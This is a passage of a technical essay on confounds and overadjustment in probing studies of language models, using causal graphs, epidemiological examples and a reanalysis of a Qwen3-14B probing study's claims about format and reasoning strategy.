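Researchers have a practical reason to residualize the hidden state instead of giving the probe the format variables as extra inputs. When format already predicts strategy well, the accuracy of a probe with those inputs is a poor measure of what else the hidden state contains. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, point out that adding a confound as a predictor does adjust the coefficients, but it tends to raise overall accuracy, so the accuracy no longer shows what the brain data contribute. In the invented example, format alone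 predicts strategy with 95.0 percent accuracy, and adding the strategy coordinate raises this to only 96.0 percent, even though the coordinate encodes strategy at full strength.

The difference between the two procedures matters most when the correlation is perfect. The residual of *S* is then zero for every prompt, and the adjusted coefficient is 0/0. A regression on both variables would have no unique solution, and most software would drop one of them or give a warning. Residualizing only the hidden state avoids the division and gives chance accuracy. This looks like a finding about the model, but it results from the perfect correlation, which makes it impossible to separate *S* from format using these data.

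### The same numbers from different causes

The example so far says nothing about why format and strategy are correlated. Here are two possible explanations.

In one case, the prompt's format determines the model's strategy. The researcher flips a coin to decide whether each prompt lists answer options. For 95 percent of prompts, the model eliminates wrong answers if it sees options and derives the answer if it doesn't.

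In the other, format has no effect on the strategy, and both depend on the topic. Half the prompts are logic puzzles, which usually come with options, and half are science questions, which are usually open. The model tends to use elimination on logic and derivation on science, and it pays no attention to whether options are present. Suppose format follows this pattern 97.43 percent of the time, strategy does too, and their exceptions are independent. The two agree when both follow the pattern or both depart from it, which happens with probability

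0.9743² + 0.0257² ≈ 0.95.

Residualization lowers the strategy coordinate from 84.1 to 56.1 percent whether format causes the strategy or merely accompanies it. Each combination of format and strategy is as common in one case as in the other, and the hidden state depends on format and strategy in the same way, so every covariance, slope and probe accuracy is also the same.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by changing the format. Suppose they take the prompts with options, 95 percent of which lead the model to use elimination, and rewrite them as open questions. The share that lead to elimination will fall to 5 percent if format determines the strategy, but stay at 95 percent if topic does. No regression on the original prompts could predict which will happen.

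Standard definitions of a confound in this field leave out causation, so they don't help here. Snoek and colleagues define a confound as a variable that isn't of primary interest, correlates with the target and is encoded in the data. Format would meet this definition even if it caused the model to switch strategies. Snoek and colleagues call the variation in the data that the target shares with the confound "confounded signal" and only the rest "true signal". By that terminology, 81 percent of the strategy coordinate's covariance with strategy would be confounded, even though the coordinate contains no format.

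### Fitting the regression under cross-validation

So far we have assumed that the averages are known exactly. A real study has to estimate them from a limited sample, and it usually tests the probe by cross-validation. Brain researchers, who have used confound regression for years when decoding mental states and diagnoses from scans, have found two ways this goes wrong.

Regressing a confound out of the whole sample before cross-validation can make accuracy too low. Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, treating brain size as the confound because men's brains are larger on average. They regressed brain size out of the whole sample, then trained and tested a classifier by cross-validation. In many of the analyses, the classifier did significantly worse than guessing. To find out why, they ran the same procedure on simulated noise, where accuracy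 should have been 50 percent. Accuracy fell as they added features or strengthened the correlation between confound and target, reaching 0 percent with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation.

A classifier can get every test question wrong when the regression is fitted to the whole sample before cross-validation. Suppose a class has 250 questions and the regression has subtracted the class mean, so the 250 residuals add up to zero in each coordinate. Cross-validation holds out 50 of them for testing. If those 50 average +0.4 on some coordinate, the other 200 must average −0.1. A probe trained on the 200 learns that the class lies slightly on the negative side, but the test questions lie on the positive side. Chance differences produce the same reversal in every coordinate, and with thousands of coordinates the small errors add up to a confident wrong answer.

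The remedy is to fit the regression on the training questions only, then use its coefficients to correct the held-out questions. In simulations by Snoek and colleagues, this brought accuracy back to 50 percent. On their brain scans, accuracy was lower than without correction but still above chance. Sahoo and colleagues don't say whether they refitted the regression in each fold. Their 33.5 percent is close to what refitting would give, whereas a regression on the whole sample would probably have pushed accuracy well below a third.

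Refitting corrects only the bias from cross-validation. With enough data, accuracy would still be 56.1 percent in the 0.9 example and would still fall to chance for a label identical to source.

The second problem makes accuracy too high. To correct a held-out question, a researcher has to know its source to subtract the right mean. If source and label are the same variable, the correction uses the answer that the probe is supposed to predict. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) tested this extreme case by using the target itself as the confound on ten standard datasets. Accuracy on new data rose meaningfully for decision trees on eight of the ten datasets and for small neural networks on seven, although one might expect the correction to reduce every classifier to chance.

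Subtracting class means can make classes easier for a decision tree to tell apart. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is 1 for 51 percent of class A and 49 percent of class B, and 0 for the rest. It is almost useless for telling the classes apart. After each class's mean is subtracted, members of class A have the value 0.49 or −0.51, and members of class B have 0.51 or −0.49. A decision tree, which splits data at a series of cut-offs, can now identify the class perfectly because the four values are all different. The subtraction doesn't help logistic regression, because both classes now average zero.

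Hamdan and colleagues found the same effect in a dataset on bank customers. A small decision tree scored 0.75 without the correction and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the corrected features were almost the same as the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99. They then shuffled each original feature, which destroyed any real relation to the target. The tree now scored 0.52 without the correction and 0.98 with it, so the correction must have supplied the information.

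The confound doesn't have to be identical to the target. Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings of 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised performance from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score, which correlated 0.61 with the diagnosis, raised it to 0.91, and shuffled features still reached 0.84. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a milder case, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores, and also attributes the improvement to leakage.

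Residualization on source equalizes only the means, so a more powerful probe might detect a distinct strategy that a linear probe missed. But its success could also come from leakage. Hamdan and colleagues found that rounded features are especially prone to leakage, and language models usually store hidden states at low precision. Sahoo and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. After a different mean is subtracted from each dataset, a neural-network probe might be able to use the trailing digits of the residuals to tell which mean was subtracted. It could then score far above chance without detecting any difference in reasoning. Shuffling the hidden-state features before the regression is a useful check, because any success on shuffled features has to come from leakage. However, in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, this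 check missed leakage that was certainly present.

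## When does adjusting for a variable erase a real effect?

Adjusting for a variable erases some or all of a real effect when the variable lies on the causal path from the exposure to the outcome, or is caused by something on that path. Epidemiologists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed rules for distinguishing these variables from confounders. The same adjustment can be a mistake for one research question and necessary for another.

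### Chains, forks and colliders

The rules apply to causal graphs, diagrams without loops in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Analysts draw these graphs from what they know about the subject. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim because it rules out any direct effect between the two variables. The graph must also include every common cause of any two variables in it.

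A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Every longer path is made up of one or more of three patterns, which differ in what happens when an analyst conditions on the middle variable, for example by comparing only cases where it has the same value. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes them as follows.

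| Pattern | Arrows | Are *X* and *Y* associated? | After conditioning on *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | *X* → *Z* → *Y* | Yes, because *X* affects *Y* through *Z* | The association disappears |
| Fork | *X* ← *Z* → *Y* | Yes, because *Z* affects both | The association disappears |
| Collider | *X* → *Z* ← *Y* | No | An association appears |

Tablets affect strokes through blood pressure, so blood pressure is the middle of a chain. Age is the middle of a fork because it affects both of the variables being compared. Conditioning on the middle variable removes the association in both cases, but the association is misleading only in the fork, so adjusting for blood pressure hides a real effect of the tablets.

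Colliders are less intuitive. Textor and Liśkiewicz (2012), in *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams*, suppose that rich parents and intelligence both help applicants get into Harvard. To add invented numbers, suppose half of applicants have rich parents, half are very bright, the two traits are unrelated, and Harvard admits everyone with at least one of them. Of every 300 students, 100 then have both, 100 have only rich parents and 100 are only bright. Half of the students with rich parents are bright, compared with all of the others. A survey at Harvard would therefore suggest that children of rich parents are less intelligent, although this isn't true among applicants.

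Conditioning on an effect of the middle variable is a weaker version of conditioning on the variable itself. It partly closes a chain or a fork and partly opens a collider.

### Which variables can an analyst adjust for?

The effect of *X* on *Y* is the change in *Y* that would follow if someone set *X* from outside, as in an experiment. Researchers write *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) for the distribution of *Y* after such an intervention. It usually differs from *P*(*y* | *x*), the distribution among cases that happen to have that value of *X*, because some open paths between *X* and *Y* are not causal. A causal path follows the arrows forward from *X* to *Y*. An analyst who adjusts for a set of variables *Z* estimates the effect from

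Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*),

where the sum runs over all values *z*. This means looking at the outcome separately for each value of *Z*, then averaging according to how common each value is in the whole population. The result equals *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) only for some choices of *Z*.

The best-known rule for choosing *Z* is the back-door criterion of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into *X*. The criterion has two conditions:

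1. *Z* contains no variable that *X* affects, directly or indirectly.
2. *Z* closes every back-door path from *X* to *Y*.

The analyst doesn't have to measure every common cause. Textor and Liśkiewicz imagine a study of whether coffee causes heart attacks, in which a gene makes people like both coffee and cigarettes. The back-door path runs from coffee back to the gene, then forward through smoking to heart attacks. Adjusting for smoking closes this path, even if nobody has measured the gene.

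Adding a control can also introduce bias. In another of Textor and Liśkiewicz's examples, the question is whether low education raises the risk of diabetes. Family income affects both a child's education and the mother's chance of having diabetes, which in turn affects the child's risk. Adjusting for the mother's diabetes closes this back-door path. But the mother's genes affect both her own diabetes and the child's, so her diabetes is also a collider between income and genes, and adjusting for it opens a new path. Adjusting for family income alone avoids the problem, as does adjusting for both the mother's diabetes and her genetic risk.

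The back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since some sets of variables fail it and still give the right answer. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, found a criterion that is both. For a single exposure, it has these conditions:

1. *Z* contains no variable that comes after *X* on a causal path to *Y*, and no descendant of such a variable (anything it affects, directly or indirectly).
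2. *Z* closes every non-causal path from *X* to *Y*.

The outcome is the last variable on the path, so the first condition rules out its effects too. Shpitser and colleagues proved that if *Z* breaks either condition, at least one model with the same graph exists in which adjustment gives the wrong answer. For a mediator in a simple chain, the proof takes two lines. Once *Z* is known, *X* provides no further information about *Y*, so *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = *P*(*y* | *z*). The adjustment formula then becomes

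Σ *P*(*y* | *z*) *P*(*z*) = *P*(*y*).

*X* has dropped out, so the estimated effect is zero no matter how strong the true effect is.

They also proved that a valid set stays valid after an analyst deletes every variable that *X* affects. Controlling for effects of the exposure is therefore never necessary for this kind of adjustment, as long as the data represent the whole population.

### Overadjustment

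Epidemiologists used to apply "overadjustment" loosely, sometimes to any analysis with too many controls. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defined overadjustment bias causally, as the bias that comes from controlling for a mediator, or for an effect of a mediator, when the researcher wants the total effect of the exposure. The paper distinguishes this from unnecessary adjustment, which changes the precision of an estimate but not its expected value. A larger sample makes up for lost precision but doesn't reduce overadjustment bias.

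*When AI Generates Covariates* (Fujita and Hattori, 2026) shows how to calculate the size of the bias when all the relationships are linear. Suppose one unit of exposure raises the mediator by *a*, one unit of the mediator raises the outcome by *b*, and one unit of exposure directly raises the outcome by *c*. The total effect is *c* + *ab*, but a regression that includes the mediator gives only *c*. If *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the estimate falls from 7 to 1.

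Overadjustment can also make an effect look larger or reverse its sign. This happens when the path through the mediator works against the rest of the effect, because adjustment removes the opposing part. Smit and colleagues simulated a study of education and breast cancer in which education reduced smoking, smoking raised the risk of cancer, and education raised the risk by other routes. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points.

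Adjusting for a mediator can erase a real effect without any sign of error in the output. In *DoWhy*, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 datasets in which a treatment affected the outcome only through a mediator, with a true effect of 10. An analyst who mistook the mediator for a confounder would get an estimate of zero with a narrow confidence interval, and might conclude that the treatment does nothing.

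Linear regression shows why the data can't settle the matter. For variables scaled to have a variance of 1, Cinelli and colleagues give the coefficient of *X* after adjustment for *Z* as

(*σ*ₓᵧ − *σ*ₓ₂*σ*ᵧ₂) / (1 − *σ*ₓ₂²),

where *σ*ₓᵧ is the covariance of *X* and *Y*, and the subscript 2 stands for *Z*. If *σ*ₓ₂ is 0.8, *σ*ᵧ₂ is 0.5 and *σ*ₓᵧ is 0.4, the coefficient is zero. These covariances fit a fork, in which *X* really has no effect on *Y*. They fit a chain equally well, in which the total effect is 0.4.

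Many researchers don't clearly distinguish confounders from mediators. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* covered 84 systematic reviews. Only four clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and only two included causal diagrams.

### Adjusting for a proxy of a mediator

Researchers often can't measure a mediator, but they may adjust for something that it affects. Schisterman and colleagues worked out how much of the real effect survives. In their model, an exposure *E* affects an unmeasured mediator *U*, which affects both the outcome *D* and a measured proxy *M*. Leaving out constants, the equations are

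*U* = *β*ᵤ*E* + *ε*ᵤ

*M* = *βU* + *ε*ₘ

*D* = *γU* + *ε*.

The second equation has no term for *E* because the exposure affects the proxy only through the mediator. The mediator affects the proxy with strength *β*. The noise terms *ε* are independent and have variance 1. The exposure affects the outcome only through *U*, so its total effect is *γβ*ᵤ.

A regression of *D* on *E* and *M* in effect uses both to predict *U*. From *E* alone, the prediction is *β*ᵤ*E*, and its error is *ε*ᵤ. The proxy provides information about that error, because

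*M* − *ββ*ᵤ*E* = *βε*ᵤ + *ε*ₘ.

The right-hand side has a variance of 1 + *β*² and a covariance of *β* with *ε*ᵤ. The best linear prediction of *ε*ᵤ is therefore *β*/(1 + *β*²) times the left-hand side. Adding this to *β*ᵤ*E* and collecting the terms in *E* gives

*β*ᵤ*E* × (1 − *β*²/(1 + *β*²)) = *β*ᵤ*E* / (1 + *β*²).

Multiplying by *γ* gives the estimated effect of the exposure on the outcome, *γβ*ᵤ/(1 + *β*²). Adjusting for the proxy therefore divides the true effect by 1 + *β*². If *β*ᵤ = 2 and *γ* = 3, the true effect is 6, and the estimates are as follows.

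| Effect of mediator on proxy (*β*) | Share of the effect that survives | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.6 |

The share of the effect that remains after adjustment doesn't depend on *β*ᵤ or *γ*, so strong effects shrink by the same proportion as weak ones. It never reaches zero, because an imperfect proxy can't fully block the path. If the proxy were less noisy, less of the effect would remain.

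Unlike adjusting for an effect of the mediator, adjusting for a cause of it can leave the estimate unbiased. Suppose researchers study whether body weight affects a disease of pregnancy through fats in the blood, and diet also affects those fats but is unrelated to weight. Holding diet fixed leaves the path from weight to disease open, so adjusting for diet causes no bias and may make the estimate more precise.

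### Smoking, birth weight and infant deaths

Schisterman and colleagues used maternal smoking and infant deaths in the first 28 days of life to illustrate the problem. They analyzed 10,035,444 US births from 1999 to 2001, excluding records with missing information and all births in California, which had no data on smoking. About 12 percent of the mothers reported smoking before pregnancy, and 219 of every 100,000 infants died within the 28 days.

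Infants of smokers were 2.49 times as likely to die as other infants (95 percent confidence interval 2.41 to 2.56). Among infants of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03 (1.97 to 2.09). The absolute difference fell from 274 to 228 deaths per 100,000 births.

With ten million births, chance can't explain the drop. Overadjustment would also change the estimate, so the drop alone doesn't justify adjusting for birth weight. Some analysts would adjust for it anyway, because they keep any control that noticeably changes the estimate. In the graph that Schisterman and colleagues consider plausible, smoking impairs fetal development, which affects both birth weight and survival. Birth weight is then a proxy for a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect they want to measure.

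Suppose instead that poverty makes women more likely to smoke and also impairs fetal development. Birth weight would then carry some information about poverty, a confounder, and adjusting for it might bring the estimate closer to the truth. Either causal graph can produce the fall from 2.49 to 2.03. The 2.49 figure may also be wrong, because it doesn't adjust for any other differences between smokers and non-smokers. To choose between the figures, researchers need to know what else affects smoking, fetal development and survival, and to measure the confounders.

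### Total and direct effects

Some researchers do want to hold a mediator fixed. For instance, they might ask whether smoking harms infants by any route other than low birth weight. That would be a direct effect, and estimating it requires a different analysis than the total effect does.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of discrimination in hiring. A court wants to know whether an employer would have treated an applicant differently if only the applicant's sex had been different. The court has to hold qualifications fixed, even though they may be a mediator, because sex can affect access to education. A sociologist who wants to know how much being a woman reduces the chance of being hired, by any route, should let qualifications vary.

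Direct effects come in more than one kind. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing *X* while setting the mediator to the same chosen value for everyone. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this idea to work by Robins in 1986. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing *X* while each person's mediator stays at the value it would have had without the change. In Pearl's notation, with *x*\* as the starting value of *X*, they are

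controlled: *E*(*Y* with *X* = *x* and *Z* = *z*) − *E*(*Y* with *X* = *x*\* and *Z* = *z*)

natural: *E*(*Y* with *X* = *x* and *Z* as it would be under *x*\*) − *E*(*Y* with *X* = *x*\*).

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the same patient has these effects:

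| Quantity | Aspirin in the comparison | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Taken only with the drug | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect | Always taken | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect | Never taken | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | Kept at the untreated level, which is none | 0 |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. In linear models without interactions, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal, but here the drug and the aspirin interact.

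An experiment can measure the controlled direct effect by randomizing both the exposure and the mediator. The natural direct effect is harder to measure because a researcher would have to observe the same patient with and without treatment. Researchers studying mediation inside a language model can make a similar comparison more easily, by running the model twice on the same prompt. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), in most settings researchers also can't identify natural effects if the exposure affects a variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

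Fujita and Hattori therefore say that adjusting for a mediator changes the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, but is not an error in itself. They recommend choosing the estimand before the controls.

### When the mediator and outcome share a cause

Controlling for a mediator can bias even an estimate of the direct effect. If another variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, the mediator is also a collider, and conditioning on it opens a noncausal path between the cause and the outcome.

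This may explain a well-known puzzle about birth weight. Infants of smokers are more likely to die overall, but among infants with low birth weight, those of smokers are less likely to die. Cinelli and colleagues explain that smoking is only one cause of low birth weight. When a non-smoker's infant is small, there must be another cause, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

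An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose smoking has no effect on survival, but every infant of a smoker is small, and so is every infant with a birth defect. One infant in ten has a defect, whether or not the mother smokes. The risk of death is 20 percent with a defect and 1 percent without. All small infants of non-smokers have a defect, so 20 percent of them die. Only a tenth of the small infants of smokers have one, so their risk is

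0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

Among small infants, smoking seems to prevent most deaths, though it actually does nothing.

Controlling for the mediator can give the wrong answer for both the total and the direct effect. Suppose *X* affects *Y* only through *Z*, and an unmeasured variable *U* affects both *Z* and *Y*. On a scale where every variable has a variance of 1, let the strength of the arrow from *X* to *Z* be 0.5, from *Z* to *Y* 0.4, and from *U* to each of *Z* and *Y* 0.6. The total effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the direct effect is zero. By the formula of Cinelli and colleagues, the coefficient after adjustment for *Z* is

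−(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.24.

The analyst would report a negative effect even though the total effect is positive and there is no direct effect. Adjusting for *U* as well would give the correct direct effect, but only if someone has measured *U*.

### Variables that come after the exposure

Many researchers follow the rule of never controlling for a post-treatment variable, which is one that comes after the exposure. Schisterman and colleagues recommend a version of this rule in which analysts don't control for anything the exposure affects. The rule protects an analyst who wants a total effect from most of the mistakes described so far, but it has exceptions, and following it doesn't guarantee a correct estimate.

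Adjusting for an effect of the exposure doesn't always bias the estimate. If a drug turns urine orange and the color has no other connection with recovery, adjusting for color causes no bias, but it may make the estimate less precise because treatment varies less among patients with the same urine color.

Controlling for an effect of the exposure can even be useful when the sample is not representative. Suppose that in a trial the drug causes nausea, nausea makes patients drop out, and patients in good general health are more likely to stay and to recover. Among those who stay, treated patients will tend to be healthier, since they stayed despite the nausea. This makes the drug look better than it is, and controlling for nausea removes the bias. If each of the four effects that create the bias has a strength of 0.6 and the drug's true effect is 0.30, the linear formula of Cinelli and colleagues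 gives an estimate of 0.45 without the control and 0.30 with it. The proof by Shpitser and colleagues that such controls are unnecessary doesn't cover samples that have already lost some patients.

A variable can also come after the exposure without being an effect of it. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) gives an example in which an unmeasured common cause affects the exposure directly and the outcome through a later variable. Adjusting for the later variable closes the back-door path without blocking the causal path.

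Variables that come before the exposure aren't always safe to adjust for either. In the education example, the mother's diabetes comes before the child's schooling but is still a bad control on its own. A variable that affects only the exposure can also be a bad control. If there is an unmeasured confounder, adjusting for this variable makes the existing bias worse, because it removes unconfounded variation in the exposure and leaves the confounded part. In linear models with variances of 1, the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *λ*²), where *λ* is the strength of the arrow from the control to the exposure. With *λ* = 0.8, the bias is almost three times as large.

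Controlling for a variable that the outcome influences usually gives the wrong size for the exposure's effect. But if nothing else connects the exposure and the outcome, the estimate is still zero when the exposure has no effect, so an analyst can use it to test whether an effect exists, but not to measure its size.

### Overlap

Even with the right controls, adjustment requires data in which each value of the exposure occurs at each value of the controls. This condition is called overlap, or positivity. Schomaker states it as

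*P*(*X* = *x* | *Z* = *z*) > 0

for every value *z* that occurs in the population.

Suppose a study of blood pressure tablets adjusts for age, and every patient over 80 takes the tablets. The adjustment formula uses the risk of stroke among patients over 80 who don't take them. That risk is the number of strokes in the group divided by the number of patients in it, and both are zero. No method of estimation can recover the risk from these data alone.

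Overlap can fail because a combination is impossible, or because it is rare and missing from the sample. More data can solve the second problem but not the first. A regression may still produce an estimate by extrapolating from younger patients, but the estimate then depends on the same pattern continuing past 80. When the gaps are large, Schomaker suggests changing the question or the population, for example by studying only patients under 80.

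The same condition applies to direct effects. To hold a mediator fixed while changing the exposure, a researcher needs cases where the exposure differs and the mediator doesn't. If the exposure completely determines the mediator, no such cases exist.

The Qwen3-14B data completely fail the overlap condition. Adjusting for source requires comparing question types within a benchmark, but each benchmark has only one type.

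## Where does format stand in the causal graph?

Whether removing format is a mistake depends on which effect a researcher wants to measure. Format confounds the effect of a question's logic on the model's strategy, but mediates the effect of the question's source benchmark on that strategy. The overadjustment criticism therefore applies to only some of the conclusions the Qwen3-14B regression is meant to support.

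### The graph of a probing study

A causal graph of a reasoning benchmark needs a variable for a question's demand, meaning the reasoning that any solver would have to do to get from the question to the answer. The intended reasoning type is the designers' description of the demand, and it can be wrong. The graph has these arrows:

- Source → format and source → demand. A researcher who picks LogiQA gets four-option questions and problems that call for deduction.
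- Format → strategy and demand → strategy. A list of options may lead the model to eliminate, and a chain of if-then statements may lead it to derive.
- Format → hidden state, demand → hidden state and strategy → hidden state. The number of options can leave a trace even if it doesn't change how the model works.
- Strategy → response length. Format and demand may also affect length directly.

Source also determines the topic and vocabulary of the questions. These occupy the same position in the graph as format, so whatever applies to format applies to them. Only experiments can show whether format affects strategy, and how strongly.

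"Strategy" means the approach the model has chosen by the time researchers record its hidden state, which they did at the last prompt token for Qwen3-14B. If the model chooses its approach later, while writing its response, the graph has no arrow from strategy to hidden state, and no probe at that position can find the strategy.

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) drew a similar graph for Spanish sentences in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. In their graph, the meaning a writer wants to convey affects which dictionary words and grammatical features, such as gender, the writer chooses. These together determine the word forms, which determine the hidden states. In a reasoning benchmark, too, everything about a question reaches the model through its text. Format and demand are separate variables only to the extent that someone could rewrite a question to change one without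 changing the other.

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) looked for the parts of two language models that produce toxic text. It treated topic as a common cause of the prompt and the toxicity of the response. After it adjusted for topic, responsibility for toxicity appeared to spread over more of the models' MLPs. The assumption that topic is a common cause needs more defense than it gets, because a model has access to the topic only through the prompt. Topic can be a common cause only if "the prompt" means less than the full text, as it does in this analysis, which reduced each prompt to 25 numbers.

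Format's place in the causal graph depends heavily on the research question. In an invented dataset, one benchmark has 1,000 deductive questions and another has 1,000 abductive ones. Both mix formats, but in different proportions, and nothing else about the benchmarks affects the strategy.

| Demand | Format | Questions | Model eliminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Options | 800 | 720 (90%) |
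| Deductive | Open | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Abductive | Options | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Abductive | Open | 800 | 80 (10%) |

The model derives the answer step by step on all the other questions. A researcher could ask four things about these data, and format has a different role in each.

| Question | Effect wanted | Role of format | Adjust for format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the demand itself change the strategy? | Demand on strategy | Confounder | Yes |
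| Does the model use different strategies on these benchmarks? | Source on strategy | Mediator | No |
| Does format select the strategy? | Format on strategy | Exposure | No, vary it |
| Does the probe detect strategy or format? | Strategy on hidden state | Common cause | Yes, on both sides |

### Does the demand itself change the strategy?

A back-door path runs from demand back to source, then forward through format to strategy. Comparing questions in the same format closes this path. Among questions with options, the model uses elimination on 90 percent of the deductive ones and 80 percent of the abductive ones. Among open questions, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. The effect of demand is 10 percentage points in both formats. A researcher who ignored format would find elimination on 760 of 1,000 deductive questions and 240 of 1,000 abductive ones, and would attribute the 52-point difference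 to demand.

The same problem comes up whenever researchers study the effect of one property of a text. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) considers a writer who decides to be polite. Politeness tends to come with other properties that also influence readers, and each opens a back-door path. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define the isolated effect of a property as its effect when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. In the invented data, the isolated effect of demand is the 10 points.

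One of their methods gives each text a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its property, given the rest of the text. A fifth of the open questions are deductive, so each of those 200 gets a weight of 5, while each of the 800 deductive questions with options gets a weight of 1.25. The two formats then have equal total weight among the deductive questions. If only one open question in a hundred were deductive, its weight would be 100, and a few unusual questions could determine the result. If none were, the weight would be undefined because the probability would be zero.

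Lin and colleagues point out that describing the rest of the text in more detail makes this worse. The added detail captures more of the confounding, but it also comes closer to revealing the property under study, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. A researcher who adjusts only for option count may miss differences in layout, but also adjusting for layout, length, vocabulary and topic will eventually identify the benchmark, and therefore the demand.

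### Does the model use different strategies on these benchmarks?

Here the exposure is source, and format is one of the ways source affects strategy. The researcher chooses the source, so nothing in the graph points into it and there is no back-door path to close. The unadjusted difference of 52 points is therefore the correct estimate of the total effect of source on strategy.

Demand contributes 10 points of the 52-point total, and format contributes the other 42. Options are 60 percentage points more common in the deductive benchmark, and they raise the rate of elimination by 70 points (0.6 × 70 = 42). Lin and colleagues call this kind of total the natural effect, meaning the effect of a property together with everything that usually accompanies it.

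Adjusting for format would be overadjustment in the strict sense. It would leave a 10-point difference and suggest that the model works in nearly the same way on both benchmarks, although it uses elimination about three times as often on one as on the other.

Format is a confounder for the effect of demand and a mediator for the effect of source. When each benchmark supplies one type of reasoning, the same labels encode both demand and source, so a researcher can switch between the two without noticing. Adjusting for format is then right for the paper's claims about demand but wrong for its claims about source.

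### Does format select the strategy?

Now format is the exposure and demand is the confounder. Adding options raises elimination from 20 to 90 percent among deductive questions and from 10 to 80 percent among abductive ones, so the effect is 70 percentage points. A researcher who didn't adjust for demand would compare 88 percent elimination on questions with options to 12 percent on open ones and estimate the effect at 76 points.

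Regressing format out of the hidden states can't help answer this question, because it erases the average difference between the two formats. The researcher needs format to vary while demand stays the same, and the surest way to do that is to write each question in both formats.

### Does the probe detect strategy or format?

Suppose a researcher labels each response as elimination or derivation and trains a probe to predict the label from the hidden state. Format affects both the strategy and the hidden state, so it is the common cause in a fork. A probe that detects only whether the prompt lists options would still predict the strategy correctly on 1,760 of the 2,000 questions, or 88 percent.

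Adjusting for format is correct in this case. Among the 1,000 prompts with options, the model uses elimination on 880 and derivation on 120. A probe that responds only to format gives all of them the same score, but one that detects strategy can still separate the two groups. Demand also affects both format and strategy, so a careful researcher would also compare within each type of demand, for example the 720 eliminations with the 80 derivations among deductive questions with options.

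The adjustment has to cover the strategy label as well as the hidden state. Format and strategy correlate at 0.76 in these data, so if only the hidden state were residualized on format, a coordinate that encodes only strategy would keep 42 percent of its covariance with strategy.

### Which claims about Qwen3-14B are overadjusted?

Sahoo and colleagues write that the model "does not substantially change how it reasons" across the three types of task, which is a claim about its behavior on the unmodified benchmarks. They base it mainly on a comparison of the written responses, which didn't involve removing format. But they also cite the fall in probe accuracy after regressing out format as support. That is overadjustment, because a model that eliminated options on αNLI and derived answers on LogiQA because of the option lists would be changing how it reasons.

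They also write that no geometry specific to reasoning remains after the subtraction. This reads more naturally as a claim about demand apart from format. An epidemiologist would agree that testing it requires adjusting for format, so the overadjustment objection doesn't apply. The problem is a lack of overlap, since no type of reasoning occurs in more than one benchmark.

Their title says that probes detect task format. To support that, they would need to separate format from anything else that could have produced the probe's score, including strategy. Adjustment is the right idea for this too, but their labels record source, so the analysis had no variation in strategy to find or rule out.

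A difference in strategy that comes only from an option list would matter to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on a new exam, or who plans to monitor its reasoning, though it may not matter to researchers who study logic. Either way, the conclusion should match the adjustment. If no difference remains after adjusting for format, the result supports the conclusion that demand has no effect beyond format, but not that the model uses one strategy.

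### Source, option count and response length

The regression on Qwen3-14B subtracted three variables, and each has a different place in the graph.

Source comes before both demand and format, so the back-door criterion allows a researcher to adjust for it when estimating the effect of demand. The obstacle is again a lack of overlap. Amini and colleagues met this problem in Spanish, where the inanimate noun *puente* (bridge) is always masculine. They could not use text to see how a model would represent it as feminine, so they studied only animate nouns, such as *programador* and *programadora*.

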